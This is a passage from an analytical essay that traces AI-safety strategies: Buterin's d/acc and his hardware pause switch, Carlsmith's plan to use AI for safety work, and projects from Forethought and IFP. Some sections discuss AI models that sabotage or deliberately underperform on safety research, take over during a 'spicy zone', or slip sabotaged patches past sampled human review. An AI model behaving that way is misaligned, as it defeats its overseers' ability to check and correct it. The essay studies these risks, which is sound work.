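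If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. The purpose would be to give humanity time to prepare if near-superintelligent AI began to do dangerous things. One version works through the hardware:

- Manufacturers put a secure chip in industrial AI hardware, leaving consumer devices alone.
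- The hardware keeps running only if it receives signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.
- The same signatures work for every device, so the three bodies cannot shut down one country or company and spare another.

If any of the bodies withheld its signature, all the covered hardware would stop within about a week. Buterin thought this would make military exemptions difficult and would burden developers little until someone used it to force a shutdown. He preferred this scheme to a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits.

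The design makes it easy to stop the world's industrial AI, which is useful in an emergency, but it also lets any one of the three bodies do so alone. If each has a 5% chance in a given year of refusing approval for a bad reason, such as a political quarrel, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%. A second difficulty is that hardware already in data centres lacks the chip. Before an emergency, governments would have to agree on the scheme and manufacturers would have to replace much of the existing hardware. If timelines are as short as the case for a pause assumes, there may not be time for this. Registering hardware and tracking its location, which Buterin also mentions, might be quicker.

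### How much of the original position survives

Buterin had already come close to the idea of a pause in 2023, so his later plan to switch off most of the world's AI computing is less of a reversal than the word "accelerationism" suggests. He had polled his followers on whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolised by one group with a ten-year lead. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, though Nielsen pointed out that people who follow a founder of Ethereum tend to dislike central control to begin with. Buterin went on to ask whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing a few developers.

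Buterin kept the same order of priorities in 2025. He called both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. In his view, a pause only makes sense if people use it to build something more stable, which for him is still d/acc, with cyber defence against an AI that hacks computers, biological defence against one that makes a plague, and information defence against one that manipulates people. He argued that a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. He gave no evidence for this ratio, although much of the case for a short pause depends on it.

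Buterin gave up the idea that faster defence could be enough by itself. If superintelligence is close, his plan also needs a way to pause AI development, and the one he describes requires international institutions with a great deal of power. He limits that power by making it apply equally to everyone and allowing its use only for a pause. This is a reasonable compromise, but it is less decentralized than anything in the first essay.

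The laptop argument also leads to Nielsen's deepest objection, which Buterin does not answer in his revision. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be trivial to make once somebody knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such technologies exist. But if some do, he thinks the only workable protection may be for nobody to discover them, and open, accelerated research makes that harder.

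### Buterin's statements in 2026

Over the year, Buterin became more willing to slow AI down. In February he still emphasised direction, and Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) quotes him rejecting "undifferentiated acceleration". CoinGape reported that in September he called cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring", provided that people organise themselves properly. By 3 November he was warning in a speech in Mumbai that AI was invalidating old security assumptions, according to Faridi's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Argues AI Is Undermining Crypto Security Assumptions* (2026). These statements are compatible if defenders eventually win but are vulnerable until they replace their old software.

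That interval explains his interest in delay. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reported that he praised the Chinese company Moonshot AI for leaving advanced hacking skills out of a model's training data, and said the world needs as much time as possible to check old code and verify new code. He considered it much less harmful to restrict what a model can do than to restrict who may use it. This view is hard to reconcile with trusted access, which gives vetted defenders a capable model earlier or with fewer restrictions than the public.

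Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reported on 3 November that Buterin thought there was no prospect of putting a brake on AI. Five days later he publicly welcomed one. Voters in ten US states had just decided 41 local measures on data centres, many of them to limit construction, and he wrote that slowing the growth of computing power "seems quite net good". Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, sets out his reasons. Better algorithms would let existing data centres do in four years, or sooner, what larger ones could do in two. The extra time would help people prepare for cyberattacks and biological risks. Science would lose much less than a year for each year of delay to AI, because many other things hold research back. (A person can doubt that a brake will come and still want it.)

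In 2025, Buterin proposed an emergency switch that would stay unused until AI did something alarming. In 2026 he went further and favoured slowing the build-up of computing power immediately, which he said he could defend without any argument about AI doom.

Later that month, Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, opposed a plan for safety-minded companies to race to build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. He claimed only medium confidence in his views. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) describes one of his alternatives, a "transparent sandbox" that would split a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, between countries so that no single organisation held them all. Buterin also expressed sympathy for companies that publish their weights. Both approaches spread power, but the sandbox would make a pause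 easier, because countries could stop a model by withholding their parts of it. Publishing weights makes a pause harder, because nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

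## Plans to have advanced AI do the defensive work

In the 2021 agenda, engineers would use machine learning to build defensive tools such as intrusion detectors. Under several later plans, AI models would also do the engineers' work of reading old code, rewriting it, testing the result and looking for the next weakness. Buterin hoped that AI would speed up defensive work, and these plans depend on it doing so.

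One reason for these plans is that skilled labour is scarce. *The Great Refactor* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that people already know how to make software much safer but cannot afford the work. Moving even a moderately large program into a safer programming language typically takes expert engineers several person-years. A handful of volunteers may maintain a library (a shared piece of code) that thousands of companies rely on. If AI makes this labour cheap, organisations could afford work that nobody would pay for today.

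The other reason is that attackers and AI developers will have access to the same AI labour. If they use it and defenders don't, defenders will fall behind.

### A race between two loops

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes this as a race between two feedback loops. In the first, capable AI models help developers build more capable ones. In the second, people use models they can run safely to improve their protections, which then let them safely run more capable models. He wants the second loop to outpace or restrain the first.

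Suppose, for illustration, that capability research and safety research each make one unit of progress a year, until AI makes capability research five times faster. Two years later, capability has advanced by ten units and safety by two. If AI had sped up both equally, both would have advanced by ten.

Carlsmith describes three kinds of protection: the ability to make a new level of capability safe, to judge how dangerous it would be, and to hold back when it is too dangerous. AI could help with all three. It could run alignment experiments, which he considers the most important use, forecast the effects of a new model, or help rival developers negotiate a slowdown and check that everyone keeps to it. He counts military enforcement of such limits among the scariest uses.

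His list also includes work on the world outside the models, where AI could prove that programs are secure, watch for AI systems operating without permission, block attempts to manipulate people, and help develop quick disease tests and better protective equipment. The 2021 agenda put such work in a separate area from alignment. Carlsmith would give both to the same AI labour, with the shared purpose of stopping AI systems from seizing power. This makes his plan narrower than d/acc, which also covers ordinary pandemics and human tyrants.

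### Useful enough, not yet too dangerous

The plan works best during a period Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot". Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can by then radically improve the protections, but they still have no realistic way to take control from humanity, given the restrictions people have placed on them.

In the strategy he sets out, people first have to reach this period, or create it by restricting what models can do. They then have to stay in it for as long as possible and get the models to do a great deal of useful safety work. Finally, they hope that things will be much better afterwards.

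Better defences make the period longer, which gives the detectors and patches of the 2021 agenda a second purpose. A model might be able to take over while half the world's servers are easy to break into, but not once they are secure. People could then safely use a more capable model and put some of its extra ability into further defences.

It also affects when to slow down. If people will tolerate only one year of delay, a year inside the sweet spot allows much more safety work than a year before it, because the models can do more. But Carlsmith doubts that the amount of delay people will tolerate is fixed. An early slowdown might make a later one easier by giving governments and companies practice. He also thinks people are right to distrust anyone who plans to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment.

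The sweet spot may not exist, because models might become able to take over before they become very useful for safety. If progress is very fast, it might last only weeks. It may also differ by task, since a model may be able to help negotiators before it can do alignment research. If developers then build models that could take over, they will be relying on those models to choose not to. Carlsmith calls this the "spicy zone" and expects that restrictions alone will not be enough there.

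John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the essay sorts people's worries well but says less about real future AI systems. He also asked whose capability and whose safety the model describes, because humanity's survival depends on every developer. Carlsmith replied that he had discussed the problem of multiple actors elsewhere and had deliberately kept the model simple. Wentworth's question still matters. A careful company that spends a year in the sweet spot gains little if a careless one passes straight through it, unless the careful company's defences also protect people from the careless one's models.

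### Choosing which applications come first

On the day Carlsmith's essay appeared, the research organisation Forethought published a companion argument about particular tools, *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). It covers AI applications that would help with existential risks in general. Some, such as forecasting systems and fact-checkers, would help people see what is coming. Others would help them cooperate, for instance by negotiating on behalf of many parties at once or by inspecting weapons sites without leaking the data they collect. A third group would target specific dangers, for example by automating alignment research or by screening orders for genetic material to stop anyone from assembling a pandemic virus.

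The proposal applies differential technology development within AI. General progress will make most of these tools possible eventually, and companies will build the profitable ones soon afterwards. Forethought thinks a determined group could bring some of the others forward by months, occasionally by years. When AI is improving quickly, a few months may be enough for a defensive tool to arrive before the threat it addresses rather than after it.

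A forecasting assistant for a foreign ministry illustrates the speed-up. Before the underlying model is good enough, people collect past forecasts and their outcomes to build a test that scores new ones, write the software that lets the model search for news and check its own reasoning, and persuade an AI company to reserve computing power. They also build an interface for diplomats and earn the ministry's trust. When a capable enough model arrives, the ministry can start using it within weeks instead of after two years of preparation.

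All this assumes that general AI progress will supply the model, that users will want the tool, and that the tool will mainly help the right people. The last assumption is least certain for tools that help people cooperate. Forethought warns that a small group could use such tools to take and keep power. A government that can credibly commit to a promise could also credibly commit to a threat and use it to extort others.

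Forethought recommends that about 30% of people working on existential risk focus on these applications now, and expects that more than half may reasonably do so later. Both figures are judgements. The main practical argument, which is close to Sandberg's, is that a group can speed up a protective tool without anyone's permission.

### One fraudulent email at every stage

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues assume that dangerous AI abilities will spread. They cite an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, governments would have to supervise ever smaller developers, some of which will release models without safeguards. They therefore ask how society can reduce the harm from an ability that is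 already available.

Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message written for one person. In the example, a criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to write emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, steals secret designs and sells them to a foreign state. People can intervene before each of five stages.

| Stage | Kind of intervention | What people could do |
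|---|---|---|
| An AI company develops the model | Development | Train it to refuse requests for deceptive emails |
| The model becomes available | Diffusion | Keep it on the company's own servers and close the accounts of customers who break the rules |
| The criminal uses it to write emails | Avoidance | Make staff names and addresses hard to find, and prosecute offenders |
| An email gets the criminal into the files | Defence | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval to open secret files |
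| The foreign state builds the weapon | Remedy | Plant false designs among the real ones, and give experts reasons not to work for that state |

Adaptation covers the last three rows. Bernardi and colleagues don't rank the measures, but an example with invented numbers shows how they combine. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% of them get in, and half of those break-ins put a usable design in foreign hands. That makes ten serious losses a year. If each kind of adaptation halves its own number, criminals make 500 attempts, 1% get in, and a quarter of those break-ins cause a serious loss, for a total of 1.25 a year. But if AI also lets criminals make ten times as many attempts, the total rises to 12.5, more than the original ten.

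So defenders also need AI that can keep up with the volume. The paper recommends that governments give AI companies incentives to develop defensive systems and provide access to them. Frontier models are usually more capable than widely available ones. If defenders use that lead to find and fix flaws before widely available models can exploit them, the offence-defence balance improves. This still requires some control over diffusion, because the lead disappears if attackers get the newest models immediately.

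Much of the framework does not involve AI labour. For attacks on infrastructure, it suggests remedies such as backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. After serious election manipulation, a government could hold the vote again. The 2021 agenda lacked recovery projects of this kind.

For all of this to work, a society has to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out, measure the result and repeat the process. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to do this. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) addresses how to measure resilience. Users of the framework define the outcome, such as resilience to a particular forecast shock, and the capacities likely to affect it before they design the measurement.

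### Rewriting the world's old code

The Institute for Progress (IFP) turned the general idea into projects with budgets in *The Launch Sequence*. The collection, which began in August 2025, pairs security projects with projects to speed up science. Its foreword, *Preparing for Launch*, explains the pairing by arguing that differential technology development is incomplete if it considers only the risks of new technology, because people are already dying of old problems such as malaria.

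*The Great Refactor*, the clearest case of AI doing the work itself, targets memory errors. For example, a program might set aside ten spaces for a name but not check the name's length. A longer name spills over into whatever is stored next to it, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can take control of the program. Such errors account for an estimated 70% of vulnerabilities in code written in the languages C and C++. Rust, a newer language, rules out most of them before the program runs.

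The work would go in this order:

1. A team picks widely used libraries that have few maintainers and a good set of existing tests.
2. AI translates each library into Rust and improves its structure.
3. Automated checks run the old and new versions to see whether they behave the same way.
4. Security and Rust experts review the result.
5. The team helps maintainers and major users switch to it.

IFP wants this team to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030 for about $100 million, and estimates that this would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, at an average cost of $4.8 million per exploited vulnerability, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Removing one therefore saves about $27,000, so saving $2 billion requires removing about 75,000, or one for every 1,300 lines. If the project removed only a tenth as many, it would still save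 about twice its cost, provided that people adopt the new libraries.

The essay acknowledges that this last condition is a large one. It also predicts that attackers will switch to other methods, particularly deceiving people. The email to the arms manufacturer, for example, would work just as well if all the company's software were written in Rust.

A companion project by Miles Brundage, *Operation Patchlight* (2025), leaves code in its original language and has AI find and fix individual flaws. It asks AI companies to give the maintainers of important software early access to new models, a form of trusted access. Brundage adds that early access is not enough, because many maintainers have no time to use it. He also notes that finding more flaws only lengthens the backlog if nobody applies the patches, so he wants AI assistants that help the administrators of hospitals and power plants install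 patches.

The foreword proposes different strategies for different dangers. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a new AI ability about as quickly as attackers can, so speeding up defence may be enough. Vaccines and air disinfection take much longer to deploy than the worst pandemics take to spread, so IFP also wants to limit who gets some biological AI abilities.

It also advises defenders to leave some work until later. When the foreword appeared, proving all the software in critical infrastructure secure would have been extremely expensive, but better models might suddenly make it affordable. Until then, governments could fix their slow purchasing rules and watch inside AI companies for the first signs of a new ability. IFP calls the time between those signs and the ability's wide availability an "adaptation buffer".

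### Useful models may come too late

AI may become able to speed up AI research well before it can do much for safety. Carlsmith lists this among his practical worries, and a point in the IFP foreword supports it. AI improves fastest where training data is plentiful and real-world obstacles are few. One of the foreword's examples is the development of algorithms, which is a large part of making AI more capable. It is also much harder to tell whether a new alignment method has worked than whether a new training method has raised a test score.

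In the earlier numerical example, suppose AI starts speeding up safety research one year after it starts speeding up capability research. After two years, capability has advanced by ten units and safety by six. The four-unit gap then remains as long as both advance at the same speed. To close it, developers would have to stop capability work for about ten months while safety research continued.

In response, Forethought proposes preparing the data, tests and users beforehand, which might shorten the lag. Carlsmith proposes slowing down inside the sweet spot. The objection is also weaker for software security, because a model that can write the code for AI research can probably also translate a software library. It remains strong for alignment, where Carlsmith most wants AI's help.

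### The AI may not be trustworthy

A model might produce alignment research that looks convincing but is wrong. This could happen by mistake, or because a power-seeking model deliberately does worse on safety work than on other tasks. In either case, people have to judge work they could not have done themselves. A model capable enough to help may also be capable enough to take over, so people would need to solve much of the alignment problem before using it.

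This is why some people reject the plan altogether. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who argue that such strategies get the order wrong because people must align the AI before they can use it safely. As Carlsmith understands them, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, think that even human researchers at their current level of ability cannot do the work. They would pause AI development and enhance human intelligence first.

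Carlsmith thinks giving up on AI labour now would mean abandoning the most powerful tool available, and he wants a serious attempt before anyone concludes it has failed. He examined the objections in more detail in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (April 2025). In the summary on his Substack, he writes that "we have a real shot" but warns of many ways to fail.

In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely increasingly on AI in their safety work. Cotra works on risk assessment at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. She said that people would slow the AI down if they checked everything it did, but would give it the power to take over if they didn't.

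Suppose an AI writes 1,000 patches a day and one engineer can review 20 a day, so checking them all takes 50 engineers. A company with five engineers can check a random tenth of the patches, and a single sabotaged patch has a 90% chance of getting through even if reviewers catch every sabotaged patch they check. IFP had already observed that human review, rather than translation, was becoming the main limit on moving code to Rust.

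The best reply is to start with work that is easier to check than to do. Formal verification is one example, because a computer can check a proof even if its author is untrustworthy, although defining "secure" remains difficult. Comparing two versions of a program is less reliable, because a hidden flaw may appear only on an input that nobody tests. Research on a model's motives has no comparable check. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that when AI produces more than people can supervise, people start relying on AI auditors, a kind of dependence that their own framework treats as a route to losing control.

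### Hospitals and ministries may not speed up

AI can write a patch in minutes, but American hospitals take an average of 491 days to install critical updates on their equipment, according to *Operation Patchlight*. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood, and they worry that AI will create problems faster than institutions can respond.

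The organisations with the fewest staff are in the worst position. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examined organisations that lag behind in security and found substantial exposure across the economy, with only limited relief from AI's improvements to defence. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, gives a more hopeful account of what AI could do at machine speed, but also concludes that the benefits will not reach defenders automatically.

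Buterin gave a bolder reply in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast and, in one version, ends in catastrophe. Buterin finds it inconsistent that this version expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029 but leaves everyone else's ability to defend themselves roughly where it is today. He agrees that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but argues that a world with those cures could do far more.

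He is right that a forecast should not assume AI speeds up only the attacker. But people would still have to install the defences, while an attacker may need only one laboratory. He also assumes that the AI supplying the cures would be willing to build defences against itself.

A more modest answer is to start on the slow parts before the AI is ready, as IFP proposes for government purchasing. In January 2026, IFP called for new proposals for projects to adapt institutions, alongside projects for science and security.

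### A reason not to slow down

A company could use the promise of AI safety work to justify building more dangerous models, since the work requires capable models. Carlsmith acknowledges that companies may use his proposal this way. He adds that it could make people complacent about what humans still have to do, and draw effort away from restraint.

Forethought prefers tools that need nobody's permission, which makes the last worry more serious. If each funder and researcher chooses the work that is easiest to do alone, fewer will be left to negotiate limits on AI. Forethought would answer that some of the tools are meant to make those limits easier to agree on and verify, but that helps only if governments use the tools for that purpose.

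Carlsmith's own strategy includes staying in the sweet spot for as long as possible. Without that step, the strategy is close to ordinary AI development with a larger safety budget. A company that cites the strategy should therefore be able to say which dangerous ability would make it stop, and who outside the company could tell whether it had stopped.

In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2027*, argued for starting with a slowdown. His "Plan A" would replace the race to superintelligence with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. Part of that time would go towards solving alignment. AI could still do much of the work, and people would have years instead of months to check it.

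## What the documents show about who influenced whom

There is little documentary evidence that the 2021 systemic safety agenda influenced d/acc or the plans to use AI labour for defence. The agenda came first and proposed some of the same tools, but this does not show that it influenced the later programmes. Several of the recorded links run in the opposite direction, from people who later worked on those programmes to the agenda.

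### What would count as evidence

The best evidence of influence is a citation at the point where the later author uses the idea. A citation elsewhere in the text shows only that the author knew of the earlier work.

Shared contributors are weaker evidence of influence. Someone who worked on both texts could easily have carried the idea from one to the other, but may have contributed something else entirely. A report with 26 authors can also share contributors with half the work in a small field.

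If two authors reach the same idea independently, no document will show it directly. Independence has to be inferred from dates, from the sources the later author names, and from how obvious the idea was. A teacher would suspect copying if two students both answered that water boils at 137°C, but not if both answered 100°C.

Others could plausibly have arrived at much of the 2021 agenda independently. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves cite a 1997 paper on using machine learning to detect intruders, so someone could have proposed AI for cyberdefence in 2025 without having read their work. The idea of speeding up defence is far older. Sandberg opens his chapter with the followers of Mo Zi, a philosopher of China's Warring States era. They spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

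*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) clearly influenced a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which makes the pair a useful comparison. They cited the earlier research agenda and said that their discussion of robustness and parts of alignment extended its themes. Two of its six authors, Schulman and Steinhardt, also co-wrote the 2021 paper. Hendrycks and colleagues listed systemic safety among their additions, so they did not think they had inherited it from the 2016 agenda.

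### What the 2021 agenda drew on

The paper's 210 references include one work by Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom argues there that some future invention may, by default, destroy the civilisation that discovers it, and he restates the principle of differential technology development. But Hendrycks and colleagues cited the work for a different point in their pages on monitoring, that people might use ML to help design new weapons. They did not cite the 2002 article in which Bostrom named the principle, or his 2014 book.

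The 2021 paper cites the 26-author report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), in the monitoring pages too, to support using anomaly detectors (programs that flag unusual activity) against people who misuse ML systems. Yet the report seems an obvious source for systemic safety, since it is about forecasting, preventing and mitigating the harm that people could do with AI. Steinhardt, one of the four who wrote the 2021 paper, also co-wrote the report, so he knew it well.

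The systemic safety pages draw on other sources. For cyberdefence, they cite technical papers on intruders, disguised malware and code generation. For forecasting, they cite Philip Tetlock's work on unusually accurate human forecasters and a study of how leaders judged the Berlin crises between 1946 and 1962. The paper's appendix adapts its categories of risk from a US Department of Defense framework.

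That appendix also illustrates how the four areas differ, using a wet floor as the hazard. A sign that keeps people away from the floor corresponds to monitoring. Young adults are less likely than old people to be badly hurt if they fall, which corresponds to robustness. A fan that dries the floor corresponds to systemic safety.

The example also helps separate the later ideas. Differential technology development means getting the fan before the floor is wet. Buterin would want every household to be able to build its own fan. Under the AI-labour plans, AI would design, build and run fans fast enough to keep up with a growing leak. All of these people want a dry floor, but that aim is too general to show that one of them learned it from another.

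### Whom the later authors credit

Buterin explicitly traces the core idea of d/acc to differential technology development, a concept from the literature of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He recommends the 2022 exposition by researchers at Oxford, and tells effective altruists that d/acc is a "re-branding" of the idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

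Neither the 2023 essay nor Buterin's 2025 revision mentions *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* or systemic safety by name. The 2023 essay lists eight outlooks compatible with d/acc, including libertarianism, public health advocacy and solarpunk (an optimistic environmental movement), but ML safety research is not on the list.

Buterin often cites by hyperlink, so a missing name in his essays is weaker evidence against influence than it would be in an academic paper. In 2025, for example, he warned about centralized control by quoting a scenario in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. The scenario comes from Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, but Buterin's text names neither Bostrom nor the paper.

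Both d/acc and the 2021 agenda draw on Bostrom's paper. The follow-up post that Hendrycks co-wrote in 2022 also mentions it, and suggests that anomaly detectors might spot a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that destroys its inventors. Buterin instead took from the paper an example of surveillance that goes too far.

The 2023 essay also suggests a separate origin. For cyber defence, Buterin lists secure chips in phones, applications that run inside a browser, hardened operating systems, replacements for passwords, and cryptography. Systemic safety by definition involves machine learning, and almost none of these measures do. His biological programme grew out of the response to Covid, and a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021 paid for it. The agenda dates from the same year, but its systemic safety pages contain no project on disease.

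The closest match is forecasting. Buterin likes prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He complains that only the most prominent markets attract many traders, and suggests letting AIs trade in them. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted machines to forecast, but they did not propose a market.

When Sandberg and his four co-authors announced their 2022 paper on differential technology development, they credited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with articulating the concept. They said that it had already been widely discussed within a limited community, and that their manuscript had been in progress for some time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper is dated 8 September 2022, about a year after the 2021 agenda. The agenda could therefore have influenced the paper's details, but not its basic idea, which was by then twenty years old.

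### The people in between

Allan Dafoe, who worked on AI governance at Oxford, is the strongest personal link between systemic safety and differential technology development. He co-wrote the 2022 paper on differential technology development and, with Steinhardt, the 2018 report on malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues cite three more of his works in the systemic safety pages alone, two to support their remark that technical work needs policy and governance alongside it and one on cooperative AI.

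These citations show Dafoe's work influencing the 2021 agenda. They do not show the agenda influencing Dafoe.

The same is true of Miles Brundage, whose *Operation Patchlight* (2025) proposes using AI to find and fix flaws in important software. He was the first author of the 2018 report and of a 2020 paper on how AI developers can make claims that outsiders can check, which the systemic safety pages cite. So Brundage was writing about attacks that use AI, with one of the agenda's authors, three years before the agenda appeared. His later project may have been influenced by the agenda, but his own earlier work is enough to explain it.

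In the 2022 follow-up post, Hendrycks and his co-author refer readers to a report by Carlsmith for a fuller account of why AI systems might seek power. Hendrycks is again citing someone who later planned for AI labour, and the citation concerns alignment rather than systemic safety.

The documents show little overlap between Buterin's circle and the people behind the 2021 agenda. In 2023 Buterin thanked eight people by name for feedback and review, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Jaan Tallinn, who funds work on existential risk, so he was clearly talking to people concerned about AI. But none of the eight wrote the 2021 agenda or is among the 18 people thanked in it. Buterin's acknowledgements end with "and others", so he may still have talked with someone involved in the agenda.

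Some of the authors also shared a funder. The foundation Open Philanthropy supported Hendrycks with a fellowship when he wrote the agenda, and it funded the doctoral research of Jonas Sandbrink, the 2022 paper's first author. Sharing a funder makes people more likely to meet and read each other's work, but it doesn't establish whether these authors did.

### Where the four authors went

The most direct continuation is in Hendrycks's own work. In the 2022 post, he and his co-author reported that they were developing benchmarks, or standard tests, for how well ML systems forecast geopolitical events. The 2021 paper had proposed this work about a year earlier.

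Hendrycks later moved to the Center for AI Safety and worked on *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper about how states should handle their rivalry over advanced AI. The 2021 agenda had proposed using better judgement to reduce "turbulence", by which it meant rivalry and crises between states. Steinhardt went on to research machine forecasting, and Carlini to study how AI can discover software vulnerabilities. Both subjects appear in the agenda's systemic safety pages.

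These careers suggest that the fourth area of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was more than a section added for completeness and then forgotten, but they are much weaker evidence that the paper caused the later work. People tend to write research agendas about subjects that already interest them. Carlini had been publishing attacks on ML systems since at least 2017, and Steinhardt had helped write about malicious uses of AI in 2018. Each might have done the same later research without the paper. Signing an agenda also doesn't commit someone to all of it. Schulman's earlier *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was about accidents inside ML systems, and his name on the 2021 paper doesn't show which of its four areas he cared about most.

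Some later studies of AI and software flaws may also have arisen independently of this earlier work. Once models could write good code, many people had reason to ask whether those models could also find bugs in it.

### The dates

The chronology settles a few questions that resemblance leaves open.

| Date | Work or event | Recorded connection |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bostrom names differential technology development | The 2021 agenda does not cite the article |
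| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | The 2022 paper's announcement credits it |
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Schulman and Steinhardt co-write it; the 2021 agenda extends it |
| 2018 | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Brundage, Dafoe and Steinhardt are among its authors; the 2021 agenda cites it |
| 2019 | *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* | The 2021 agenda cites it; Buterin later quotes it |
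| September 2021 | *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | Proposes systemic safety, at first called "External Safety" |
| 2022 | Follow-up post by Hendrycks and a co-author | Restates the 2021 areas; refers to Carlsmith |
| September 2022 | Oxford paper on differential technology development | Dafoe is a co-author |
| November 2023 | Buterin proposes d/acc | Credits differential technology development and the Oxford paper |
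| 2024 | *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* | Shares the aim of reducing harm outside the model |
| January 2025 | Buterin revises d/acc | Quotes Bostrom's "freedom tag" scenario |
| 2025 | Carlsmith and Forethought publish plans for AI labour | Hendrycks had referred to Carlsmith's earlier work |
| 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Hendrycks is a co-author |
| August 2025 | IFP begins *The Launch Sequence* | Brundage contributes *Operation Patchlight* |
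| January 2026 | IFP calls for further projects | Continues its own 2025 programme |

D/acc soon inspired "def/acc at EF", a programme at Entrepreneur First, which helps people found companies. The programme's name makes the link easy to trace, and 80,000 Hours directed listeners to it in the introduction to its 2024 interview with Buterin. Buterin's essays do not borrow the term "systemic safety" in a similar way, so any influence from that research is harder to trace.

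### Ancestor, parallel or shared source

Bostrom published the principle of differential technology development 19 years before the 2021 agenda, so systemic safety is not its "ancestor" in the sense of having come first. The principle may have influenced the agenda through *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* or through Steinhardt's contact with Dafoe, but no citation shows that it guided the choice of projects. It is safest to describe the two as parallel lines of work, with some of the same people close to both.

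D/acc has a documented ancestor in differential technology development. D/acc and systemic safety are parallel lines of work that share Bostrom's 2019 paper as a source for a few points. Buterin could have read the 2021 agenda, but his argument makes sense without it, and the two differ on tools, biology and who should control the defences.

The AI-labour plans are the hardest to classify. The 2021 paper anticipated one of their tools when it predicted that ML would repair software as well as find its flaws, a prediction close to *Operation Patchlight*. But it did not include the strategy of using each generation of AI to make the next one safe, which is the main idea in Carlsmith's plan. Here too, the paper is better described as a parallel than an ancestor, though Brundage's work with Steinhardt in 2018 is some evidence of a shared background.

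The term "ancestor" fits systemic safety research best in relation to the work closest to it, the forecasting benchmarks and the ML Safety community's pages. Those pages kept both the name and the list of topics.

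## Central institutions or decentralized defence: the arguments

The 2021 agenda proposed better forecasts for political leaders and military headquarters, while Buterin wants ordinary people to carry air testers. Both proposals aim to reduce the harm from dangerous technology, but the agenda would do so by improving the judgement and reach of governments, command centres and large firms. Buterin's proposal is an example of decentralized defence, meaning protection that many people or organisations can adopt for themselves without one authority directing it.

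### Bostrom's case for stronger institutions

The strongest argument for central institutions begins with a thought experiment in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. They could not have kept the method secret for long, and governments could not have removed every battery. Most people would never have used it, but a small fraction would have, for revenge, extortion or curiosity, and hundreds of people acting separately could each have destroyed a city.

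He hypothesises that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless societies govern themselves very differently. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

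Bostrom sees two gaps in how the world is governed. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what nearly everybody condemns, so he argues for much stronger preventive policing. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, so he also argues for global governance. His example of the second gap is a world in which a nuclear power that strikes first survives almost unharmed. Each side would then have a reason to attack out of fear of the other, and no defence that a household could install would change that.

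Bostrom wants policing to be almost perfect because partial success may help very little. Suppose 1,000 people would each carry out one attack with a new weapon, and nobody knows how many attacks would devastate civilisation. The number could be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that 1,000 attacks are enough is then 50%. If the police stop half of the attackers, the chance that the remaining 500 attacks are enough is still 45%. These numbers are invented, but Bostrom similarly estimates that halving the number of willing attackers would reduce this kind of risk by perhaps 5 or 10%.

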